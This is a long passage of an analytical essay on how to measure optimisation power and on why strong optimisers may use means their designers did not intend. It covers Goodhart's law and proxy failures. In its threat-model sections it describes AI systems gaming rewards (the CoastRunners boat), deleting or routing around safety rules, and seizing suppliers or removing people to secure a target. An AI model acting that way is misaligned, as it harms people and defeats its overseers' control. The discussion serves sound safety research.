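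In the discussion of MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's essay, one reader argued that finding the right baseline is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a sensible baseline would reflect this, but whoever works out the baseline probabilities has already largely measured how hard the task is. Another reader objected that the measure depends on ignorance. If we knew exactly how a chess program worked, its wins wouldn't surprise us, and to someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimiser. The reply was that the formula measures how surprised we would be if we supposed that no optimiser was present, whatever we actually know. This answers the objection, but it makes the measure depend on how we imagine the world without the optimiser. The baseline has much the same role as the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula, and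 nobody has found a neutral choice for either.

### Small targets and hard problems

Even with an agreed baseline, the size of a target may be a poor guide to how hard it is to hit, as Shane Legg objected in the discussion under *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space is easy to find if the ground slopes steadily towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope or the slopes lead the wrong way.

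Armstrong gives a simple case, based on a point by Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of the measure. A program's goal is to print the smallest whole number it can, so it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, there are 10 billion possible printouts and the program scores 33 bits. With room for twenty digits it scores 66, though it is no cleverer.

The measure can also rank an easy task as harder than a difficult one. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined two programs that each output 10 million bits. The first program's bits must all be the same. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power, though a few lines of code can achieve it. The second program must produce a file that plays as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores lower, but the task is much harder.

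Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because we see the solution at once. The task would be harder than the song for a solver that had to submit whole strings and learned only whether each was right or wrong. That is true, but few real problems are like this. A solver that learned how close each string was could do the first task bit by bit, and the song would again be harder.

Yudkowsky wants to distinguish how difficult a problem feels, how much optimisation power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. For example, once Deep Blue's programmers had built it, they could easily start a new game by pressing a button. But the machine still had to steer each game towards a win, so its optimisation power shouldn't count as zero.

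Yudkowsky offered the measure as a way to quantify the power of a mind, but Legg objected that it is easy to think of tasks on which a very simple program would get a massive score. Legg's objection seems right. A high score means that the result would have been rare without the optimiser, which is useful to know, but the same optimiser may be useless at anything else.

Tyler complained instead that the measure ignores effort. If effort doesn't count, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. Tyler saw no point in a measure of "optimisation power" on which a brainless algorithm gets the top score.

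The same complaint came up again under *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012), where it got a fairly good answer, which is that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and depends on what the system actually achieves. At five seconds a code, a machine needs about 14 hours to try every code on the lock. If it has all night, it will succeed and score 13.3 bits. If the police will arrive in ten minutes, it can try only 120 codes, and nearly 99 times in 100 it will score nothing. The drawback is that we can no longer measure the optimisation power of an algorithm by itself, only of an algorithm running on a certain machine for a certain time.

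Armstrong worried that the measure captures how rare a solution is, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better, and that AI would be nothing to fear. One reader replied that this would be due to the problem rather than a weakness in the AI. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99 per cent of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most the remaining 1 per cent.

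The reply is correct, but it means that bits don't measure what is at stake. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch, equally likely to be on or off, determines whether the world survives. Setting it correctly takes 1 bit. Another reader described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. It vaporises the coin, then builds machinery on the scale of a solar system to check that the coin is gone. Its score can't exceed 1 bit, because half of all tosses would have met its goal anyway. The formula measures how high an outcome ranks in the system's own preferences and leaves out the system's other effects on the world.

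### From power to intelligence

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* suggests dividing bits of optimisation power by the resources used, which makes intelligence "efficient optimization" rather than optimisation power alone. On this view natural selection is stupid, even though it produced butterflies and no engineer can build one. By Yudkowsky's estimate, natural selection took 3.85 billion years and about 10⁴⁴ experiments, and human engineers with those resources would do far better.

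Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires a system to succeed at more than one kind of task. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue is like the bee because it could only play chess. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted this definition in 2012 when they argued that machines could become far more intelligent than people.

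Under the cross-domain condition, reaching a goal by unintended means can be a sign of intelligence. Yudkowsky remarks that if Garry Kasparov, the champion whom Deep Blue beat, had been free to win by any method, he could easily have kicked the computer off the table. Deep Blue could neither foresee nor resist such a move, because its model of the world included only the chessboard. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky says that a good definition should respect the "creative shortcut", such as plucking the opponent's queen off the board. This would be cheating in a tournament, but it is intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition because the player has found a route to the goal outside the domain where everyone else was looking.

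Dividing by resources was the weakest part of the proposal. The economist Robin Hanson objected that it made little sense, and said a better model would be a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task varies with each of its inputs. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, so they would count as equally intelligent under the formula. But a random search would need about a trillion times as many tries to reach 80 bits as to reach 40, while the second mind used only twice as much computation as the first, so it is probably much better designed.

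Yudkowsky did not think production functions solved the problem. Economists can compare different inputs by their market prices, but a mind's memories and half-formed ideas have no market price. We might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds cannot be ranked.

Measuring optimisation power also requires deciding which resources to count. If we count everything, a bacterium might rate as more intelligent than a person, because it achieves little but uses almost nothing. Readers noticed a similar difficulty in Muehlhauser and Salamon, who listed extra computing hardware among the things that could make an AI more intelligent. Hardware is a resource, so by their own definition it should count against the AI.

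### Intelligence, wealth and power

Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which help people achieve unlikely goals too. The later essay *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* applies the point to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. A gift of a billion dollars would vastly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but we wouldn't say it had made them more intelligent. The cross-domain condition doesn't exclude wealth, because money is useful in nearly every domain.

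Dividing by resources might deal with the billionaire, if we count money as a resource. It works less well for a case that a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised, in which a fool learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The fool can now bring about far more than Einstein could, and the only new resource is a piece of knowledge, which we would normally count towards intelligence.

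A better remedy is to compare Einstein and the fool when both have the same options. If Einstein also had the password, the fool's advantage would disappear. In Legg and Hutter's framework, this means separating what is inside the agent and shapes its choices, such as a larger brain, from what is outside it and determines what those choices can achieve, such as a bank balance. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a man who loses his arms and legs becomes less powerful but no less intelligent, and that if he can still shape the world as he wishes, he must be very intelligent.

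The boundary isn't always clear. A person who can't hold a pen will do worse at long calculations, even though the calculations have nothing to do with hands. A computer's power supply and network connection are outside its program, but without them the program does nothing. The same machine could seem highly capable or helpless depending on where we draw the boundary.

For some purposes, a measure of optimisation power should include wealth and position. Armstrong points out that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, and doesn't regard this as a flaw, because the aim was to measure how powerful a system actually is. What an AI could do to the world depends on its bank account and its access to other computers as well as its cleverness, though its cleverness matters more for predicting what it could do if its circumstances changed.

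### The search for a better formula

Yudkowsky's measure uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. For example, suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A cautious action guarantees the middle outcome, while a gamble gives an even chance of the worst or the best.

| | Average utility | Average optimisation power in bits |
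|---|---|---|
| Cautious action | 3.00 | 0.58 |
| Doing nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Gamble | 2.00 | 0.79 |

The measure ranks the three options backwards. It gives the most bits to the gamble, which is worse than doing nothing, and the fewest to the cautious action, which is the best. Doing nothing also gets a positive score, although it optimises nothing.

The obvious fix is to use utilities, but these have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every utility, or doubling them all, doesn't change what an agent should choose, so it shouldn't change the agent's optimisation power either. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, ran into this problem with a measure based on how fast utility rises. A method by John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, converts utilities into probabilities, but doubling the utilities doubles the differences in bits between actions.

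MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome, then calculating what share of the baseline's average utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.81 bits. Changing the zero or unit of the utility scale doesn't affect the score. But adding a fourth outcome, with a utility of minus a million and no chance of happening, raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits. They rejected the measure because it was so sensitive to the worst outcome.

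Later in 2023 they listed six conditions that a measure should meet. It should vary smoothly with the probabilities and utilities, and not depend on the unit or the zero of the utility scale. An action that leaves average utility at its baseline should score zero, and an action with a higher average utility should always score more than one with a lower. Choosing between two actions by tossing a coin should score the average of their two scores. They added an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird.

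They then proved that any measure which meets the first six is expected utility on a different scale. Under the coin-toss condition, a lottery's score is the average of its parts' scores. An action is in effect a lottery over outcomes, so its score must be the average of fixed scores for each outcome. By the condition about higher averages, these scores must rank all lotteries in the same order as the utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two sets of numbers which rank every lottery in the same order can differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So the outcome scores are the old utilities with the zero moved to the baseline average.

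In the example, we might take the gap between the worst and best outcomes as the unit. The cautious action then scores (3 − 2.33)/4, or 0.17, and the gamble scores −0.08. These scores are sensible, but they add no information to the average utilities. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had hoped for something like Claude Shannon's measure of information, which revealed things that were hard to see in the probabilities. Their proof doesn't quite rule this out, because "interesting" has no formal definition and a cleverly chosen unit might still be useful. They called the proof moderately strong evidence that one of the six conditions must be dropped.

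Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the coin-toss condition. Garrabrant's measure starts with how far an action disturbs the baseline, whether or not the disturbance does any good. It then counts only the smallest disturbance that would have produced an equally good average result, so an agent that causes a large disturbance for a small gain scores no more than one that gets the same gain with a smaller disturbance. The measure is zero if average utility falls, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added a negative score for that case, based on the smallest disturbance that would bring the average back to its baseline level.

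The two researchers measured disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x))

Suppose a task has a 50 per cent chance of success under the baseline. With p as the baseline, an action that raises the chance to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits, and doing nothing scores zero. Tossing a coin to decide between them gives a 70 per cent chance of success, which scores 0.13 bits, less than the two scores' average of 0.37. The measure therefore fails the coin-toss condition, but with the negative scores added it satisfies the other five.

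Oddly, Garrabrant's proposal assigns infinitely many bits to guaranteeing the best possible outcome, unless the baseline guaranteed it too. A locksmith who was certain to open the lock would have infinite optimisation power. Swapping p and q in the formula would give the locksmith 13.3 bits, as with Yudkowsky's measure. Both versions need a baseline distribution, so the proposal doesn't help with choosing one.

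*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, returns to rankings and examines whether they can measure optimisation without utilities. Its baseline is a reference agent, such as one that does nothing. Someone still has to decide when to judge the result, and a ranking alone can't settle choices under uncertainty. Yudkowsky's bits can turn the ranking into numbers, but an agent that maximises the total of those numbers over time is maximising a reward. The essay concludes that measuring optimisation by rankings alone may have limited use.

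### Uses that need no agreed number

All these measures assess what a system has already done, but it would be more useful to know its power before switching it on. *Can we create a function that provably predicts the optimization power of intelligences?* (2009) argues that no such forecast can be reliable everywhere. If a function predicted how well programs would do, an adversary with a copy of it could destroy every program it rated highly and secretly help every program it rated poorly, so the predictions would always be wrong. Readers replied that the real world contains no such all-knowing adversary and that a forecast could still be right on average. That reply seems fair for ordinary testing, but it is less adequate if someone wants a proof that a program will perform well wherever it runs.

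People who build optimisation software rarely calculate bits. They measure the quality of a solution, the running time and the number of possibilities the program examined. These measures don't require knowing how many better solutions the program missed or how large the whole space was, and for many problems the space has no limit.

The concept can still be useful without a number. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that imprecise working definitions are justified because researchers often need to discuss a thing before they can define it exactly. For example, the concept can help us recognise design. If we found alien machinery in space with cables made of a flexible high-temperature superconductor that carried large currents, we could infer that something had optimised them. We wouldn't need to know what the electricity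 was for, because moving it without loss helps with many goals.

Yudkowsky gives a more exact version of the test about predicting Deep Blue for inferences like this. Describing a system as an optimiser is worthwhile if stating its goal and power, plus whatever they leave unexplained, is shorter than describing its behaviour directly. A coin that always lands heads fails the test, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as "it wants to land heads". The driver on the way to the airport passes, because "heading for the airport" replaces a long list of turns and predicts what the driver will do if a road is closed.

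A high score isn't always evidence for an optimiser. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* described a case in which we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though it has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance under the baseline. We need to compare how likely the result is with an optimiser and without one, and the formula gives only the probability without one.

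If two systems have the same goal, starting point and resources, and one regularly achieves higher-ranked outcomes, it is the stronger optimiser for that task. This ranking holds under any reasonable baseline, because changing the baseline changes both scores but not their order. When the tasks differ, the ranking can depend on the baseline, so it means little to say that a chess program has more bits of optimisation power than a company, or that an AI becomes dangerous at a particular number of bits. The argument that strong optimisers will use unintended means does not depend on such claims. It requires only that one system can reach higher-ranked outcomes than another, and a reason to think that its designers would not want some of those additional outcomes.

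## Why would a strong optimiser use means its designers did not intend?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, considered a learning machine that would decide when to fire missiles in a nuclear war. Its builders couldn't train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, even its survival.

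Wiener argued, against a common belief, that machines can produce things people haven't put into them. IBM already had a program that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, could beat its programmer, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. Wiener thought people could eventually understand whatever such a machine did, but perhaps only after it had finished. He warned that if we can't step in quickly enough, we need to be certain beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one "which we really desire".

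Minsky (1984) gave a version of this argument that depends less on speed, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. Minsky expected people to stop writing step-by-step programs and instead describe what they wanted, leaving other programs to work out how to do it. The more methods we leave open to a servant, human or machine, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and we may find out too late that it has misinterpreted our goals. One of Minsky's examples is Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots that exist to protect people prevent them from doing almost anything.

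In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device that contains a tiny time machine and keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, whose mother is inside a burning building, asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body away from the centre, which satisfies the request. The device selected futures only by her distance from the centre, and the owner had not specified that she should survive. It has no mind, so it can't have misunderstood the wish or acted out of spite.

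### From superintelligence to superoptimiser

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, applied this reasoning to machines far more capable than people. They thought the usual term for such a machine, "superintelligence", was misleading because the word "intelligence" has many competing definitions and carries pleasant associations. In psychologists' surveys, people link intelligence with being careful, correct and socially competent, and expect intelligent people to be more honest and reliable than others. Muehlhauser and Helm suggested that because we like intelligence, we assume it comes with other things we like.

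Muehlhauser and Helm found the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall making the same mistake. Hall had suggested that machines might turn out more moral than we are, partly because people with high IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this may be due to features of human brains and societies, and that a machine need not have anything similar.

They therefore call the machine a "superoptimizer", which means only that it is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. If its goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, it will be very good at that. Its skill gives us no reason to expect it to be honest, to decide that it has made enough paperclips, or to be moved by a moral argument.

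This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, but Muehlhauser and Helm rejected the accompanying formula because it counts only reward, and they wanted to cover goals about the state of the world, such as how many paperclips exist. They also set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which they thought might seize control of their own reward. Their superoptimiser was a hypothetical machine whose utility function assigned values to states of the world. Whether today's language models resemble it is a separate question.

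Readers of Muehlhauser's online draft disagreed about the new word. One promised to stop saying "superintelligence", while another observed that one sentence seemed to assume the machine would behave differently just because it had a new name. The word helps remove a bad reason to expect a capable machine to be kind, but it isn't a reason to expect harm.

### The Golem Genie

A golem is a creature from Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told, with unfortunate results, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable version, the Golem Genie. It announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe for ever. If nobody has prepared one, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

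They expect any existing theory to produce a bad result because the genie has two properties. The first, superpower, is an unprecedented ability to reshape the world, which lets the genie reach its goals by efficient methods that people would not expect. The second, literalness, means that the genie recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, so it ignores common sense and the subtleties of what people care about.

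Suppose we tell the genie to maximise pleasure. It might use all available matter to make copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one blissful experience. Some neuroscientists think pleasure is a "gloss" that certain parts of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. If we gave the genie the more exact goal of maximising this gloss in humans, it could rewire us to feel it while lying motionless on the ground. Telling it to satisfy people's desires wouldn't obviously help. Two people who want to win the same contest can't both succeed, so it may be easier to change people's desires than to satisfy them.

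Adding rules raises similar difficulties. If a rule such as "do not harm humans" is separate from the machine's goals, Muehlhauser and Helm expect the machine to treat it as an obstacle, and perhaps to delete it or build another machine without it. If the rule is part of the goals, someone has to define "harm" and "human", which brings back the original problem. They also doubt that a machine could safely learn ethics from examples, and retell a well-known story of uncertain origin about a neural network that the army trained to spot tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

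One reader of the draft thought the genie was a forced addition that would only make sense to people who already understood the idea of a superoptimiser. A bigger weakness is that the story just assumes the genie's two properties, superpower and literalness. Superpower includes control over matter on an enormous scale, which is much more than skill at choosing actions. Literalness does not follow from being good at achieving goals. The philosopher John Danaher, who analysed the chapter in essays for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, was unsure whether the literalness assumption was credible. He mentions a suggestion by the critic Alexander Kruel that such arguments leave out how people actually develop AI, and adds that developers might abandon a system that followed rules in counterintuitive ways.

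The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine achieves its stated goal in a way that violates what its programmers meant by it. For example, programmers tell a machine to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If they forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. As Danaher explains the idea, people have innate and learned filters that stop such plans from occurring to them, and a machine may lack those filters. Bostrom allows that the machine might know what the programmers meant, though whether that knowledge would help is disputed.

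### The argument in numbered premises

Most of these cases fit the same argument:

1. The system picks whichever option scores best on its specified objective, among the options it can find.
2. The specified objective omits some things that people value.
3. A stronger system finds more options.
4. Some of the best-scoring options sacrifice what the objective omits.
5. So a stronger system is more likely to pick an option that sacrifices something people value.

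Yudkowsky formalises this problem in *Unforeseen maximum*. Let U be the specified objective and V the programmer's own standard of what is good. The programmer thinks of several plans and correctly identifies X as the one that scores highest on U. X is also good by V, so building a machine to maximise U seems a good idea. But the machine searches a larger set of plans, which includes a plan X′ for which U(X′) > U(X) and V(X′) < V(X). The programmer wrongly assumed that no available plan would score higher on U than X.

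Yudkowsky's example comes from a 2009 conference where Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed that an AI should maximise how much better it becomes at compressing the data from its senses. Schmidhuber expected this goal to lead it to do science and make art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the machine could do better by building a device that encrypts a long string of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key. The encrypted string looks random, so the machine can't compress it at first. Once it has the key, it can compress the string to almost nothing, and it can repeat this for ever without learning anything about the universe.

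Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals supports only the premise that a stronger system finds more options. Even this needs a slightly generous reading, because a system might do better by carrying out familiar plans more skilfully. Still, a system that regularly reaches higher-ranked outcomes than another with the same resources can at least make options work that the other can't. The definition doesn't settle which objective a system pursues, what that objective leaves out, or whether the world contains harmful shortcuts.

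The premise that the system picks the best-scoring option is about how it uses its ability. Garry Kasparov was able to win most chess games but could have chosen to lose one. A chess engine fits the premise well because its program makes it play the move with the highest rating. It is harder to show that a trained neural network pursues the objective its designers specified, or any objective at all.

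The claim that objectives omit things people value is easier to believe. Wiener imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because it makes far more bottles than anyone will buy. That omission is obvious in hindsight, but people may be unable to list everything they want even when they try. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Few of the men noticed the switch, and the rest readily gave reasons for a preference they had never expressed. One said he liked her smile, although he had chosen a woman with a solemn expression.

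This is good evidence that we don't fully know our own preferences, but it does not show that every omission is dangerous. AlphaZero's reward left out everything except the result of the game, which did no harm because the program could only choose chess moves. Muehlhauser and Helm set out to specify values for an entire universe, but the owner of a bottle factory needs to specify much less. An omission matters when the system can affect what was left out, so we have to judge the premise together with the system's options.

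### Predicting the result without the moves

If we knew a machine's plan in advance, we could check it for anything the objective had left out. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why we often can't know the plan. Suppose Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur trying to guess the next move will make the same guess for both players, because the amateur can only pick the move that looks best to an amateur. But the amateur can still expect Kasparov to win, without predicting which of a huge number of possible winning positions the game will end in.

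If an amateur could reliably predict Kasparov's moves, they could play as well as Kasparov by playing those moves. A much weaker player therefore can't predict all of Kasparov's moves, however confident they are about the result.

A reader of the essay replied that this was unremarkable, because any control system works the same way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The heating has to switch on and off at irregular times to keep the temperature constant. The reader is right that a system doesn't have to be intelligent for us to predict its results without predicting its actions. But a thermostat's unpredictability is harmless because it can only turn the heating on or off, whereas we can't list everything that a machine with access to the wider world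 might do.

Yudkowsky (2015) argues in *Cognitive uncontainability* that whether an optimiser can surprise us depends largely on the size of its option space. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can master the whole game. A strong chess program will constantly surprise a beginner with its moves, but the beginner can be sure that it won't knock the board over. In a richer setting, we may fail to recognise a good plan even when we see it. Someone from the eleventh century who saw a drawing of an air conditioner wouldn't realise that it could cool a house, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

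Yudkowsky also notes that a system can surprise us without being cleverer than we are. It may be searching among options that people find hard to think about, and he thinks this explains most anecdotes about algorithms doing strange things. The CoastRunners boat, which was very bad at racing, seems to be an example. So a system doesn't have to be a strong optimiser to use unintended means, and strength isn't enough to produce them in a game as small as noughts and crosses. The argument is only that extra strength makes them more likely in a rich environment.

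We can also predict a result without being able to predict its side effects. We can be confident that a friend will get us to the airport even if we don't know the route. We can be just as confident that they won't drive through a crowded park to save time, but that confidence comes from knowing what else they care about. If all we know about a driver is that they are very good at reaching airports, we have no particular reason to expect them to avoid the park.

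### Do the best-scoring options do harm?

The argument depends heavily on the remaining premise, that some of the best-scoring options sacrifice what was omitted. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, gives a well-known defence of this premise in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. He argues that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that we may hate the result if we care about one of those variables. For example, a system that runs a factory and is scored only on how many bottles it makes may use any amount of glass, money or river water to make one more.

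*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* describes an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and new inventions 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the universe yields 10⁶⁰. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible will favour the last option. But if its target is 15, efficient methods are enough, and there seems to be no reason for it to go to extremes.

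The essay then argues that the danger returns when the world is uncertain. Suppose the AI loses points according to the square of its distance from the target, so that its utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets it makes. Its average utility is then:

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

E[v] is the average number of widgets and Var(v) is the variance, which measures how much the number fluctuates. A factory that averages 15 widgets with a variance of 4 scores −4. A factory that always makes 14 gets a better score, −1, although it never hits the target. So the AI has a reason to make its output extremely steady. It could do this by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers and, in the extreme case, removing any people who might interfere.

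The algebra is correct, but it doesn't by itself show that an AI with spare capacity would remove people. Once the variance is down to 0.01, eliminating it gains only a hundredth of a point. The AI would go to great lengths for that only if the objective didn't penalise effort, the AI kept pursuing improvements however small, and seizing control was actually possible and didn't make failure more likely. A modest target therefore gives an AI much less reason to take extreme options than a goal of making as many widgets as possible would, but it doesn't rule them out.

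Greater strength could make an optimiser more or less likely to use unintended means, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system examines options at random and picks the one with the highest score. One option in 1,000 is a harmful loophole. In the first case, the loophole scores higher than every honest plan. In the second, one option in 10,000 is an honest plan that scores higher than the loophole.

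| Options examined | Chance of using the loophole if it scores highest | Chance of using it if the rare honest plan scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 57% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

In the first case, stronger systems do more harm, as the argument predicts. In the second, a moderately strong system is the most dangerous, because it will probably find the loophole but not the better honest plan. The strongest system finds both and picks the honest one. The systems are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from their strength which case we are in. That depends on the objective and on which plans are possible in the world.

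Winning the game earns the highest possible score in chess, so AlphaZero was rewarded most for what its designers intended. The CoastRunners boat scored more by circling the lagoon than by finishing the course. Designers can try to correct an objective like the boat's by blocking loopholes as they find them. But Yudkowsky warns that when we forbid one bad option, the next-best option is often a close variant of it, as in Bostrom's example of the smiling faces. Theorems about omitted attributes define precisely some of the conditions under which the highest score goes to an unintended outcome.

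### From unwelcome means to catastrophe

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that stronger systems are more likely to sacrifice something people value. The sacrifice might be as minor as a robot arm flipping over a Lego block. Muehlhauser, Helm and Bostrom worry about something much worse, and Danaher sets out the extra steps in what he calls the "Doomsday Argument". The first premise is that if something vastly more powerful than us has goals that contradict or undermine ours, we are probably doomed. The second is that any superintelligent AI we create is likely to be vastly more powerful than us and to have such goals. The conclusion is that if we create one, we are probably doomed.

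The argument about unintended means bears mainly on the claim that the AI's goals will conflict with ours. It doesn't support the claim about power, which Danaher calls controversial because some people think we could confine a superintelligent AI and use it only to answer questions. Bostrom's case for the power claim relies on the possibility that the first superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. That possibility depends on technology and competition, and doesn't follow from any definition of intelligence.

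Bostrom separates failures that lead to human extinction, which he calls "malignant", from the many in which the AI doesn't do much. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his book, points out that a malignant failure requires a great deal of success first, because someone has to build a machine more competent than any before it. We wouldn't get a second try after such a failure, whereas OpenAI could inspect its boat and change the reward.

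Some writers argue that human values are fragile, so small errors in specifying them can lead to enormous losses. Yudkowsky, whom Danaher quotes, compares a goal system that is 90 per cent right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to the person we wanted. But in some specifications a small error has only a small effect. If we set a thermostat one degree too low, the room is one degree too cold. Values might behave like a phone number in some respects and like a thermostat in others, and the analogy doesn't help us determine which respects are which.

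Danaher also questions the standard of proof used in arguments about superintelligence. Moral philosophers often reject a theory because of a single far-fetched counterexample, and people who fear superintelligence tend to argue in the same way, as if we had to rule out disaster in every physically possible world. Danaher can see a case for this, since a sufficiently powerful machine might eventually bring about any of those worlds, but leaves the question open. The case seems weak, because such a machine would still aim for the worlds its objective ranks highly. It also depends on a machine having that much power, which people who predict doom still have to show.

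Much less has to go wrong for a system to use unwelcome means, as the CoastRunners boat did, than for it to cause a catastrophe. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) objects that an AI catastrophe requires a lot to go wrong, consistently and infallibly. That is a fair objection to the doomsday argument, which fails if any of its premises is false.

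## What can be proved about optimising an imperfect measure?

The argument about unintended means depends on whether the best-scoring options sacrifice something people value. Researchers have proved that under some conditions they do, while under others optimising an imperfect measure keeps giving better results. Most of these theorems are attempts to make Goodhart's law precise. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have found the problem before Goodhart.

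### Four ways for a measure to fail

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

- **Regressional:** the proxy correlates only imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between them. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the best players are unlikely to be the very tallest people.
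- **Extremal:** the proxy tracks the goal in the usual range but not at the extremes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars were rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles, which normally goes with shorter journeys. They blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them never got on.
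- **Causal:** the proxy goes with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy need not help. A teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for questions, may get questions that hold up the class.
- **Adversarial:** other people game the proxy for their own ends. When officials in French colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, according to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018).

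*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the extremal form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it gets stronger, with little or no warning.

### Selecting for a noisy score

Suppose a designer scores a large number of possible outputs, and each score U is the output's true value V plus an error X:

U = V + X

In the simplest case, V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among outputs that score u, the average value and the average error must add up to u. Since V and X have the same distribution, these two averages are equal, so the average value is u/2. An output that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 10 is worth 5. These scores overstate the value, but a higher score still means a better output on average, however high the score is.

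The score splits evenly because extreme values on a bell curve are rare. The probability density at v is proportional to e^(−v²/2). A score of 10 could come from a value of 5 and an error of 5, with a density proportional to e^(−25). It could also come from a value of 0 and an error of 10, but that density is proportional to e^(−50), so the even split is about 72 billion times as likely.

This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the density of large errors is proportional to 1/x³, where x is the size of the error. An error of 10 is then only eight times rarer than an error of 5. If value still follows a bell curve, a value of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than a value of 0. A very high score therefore almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary output.

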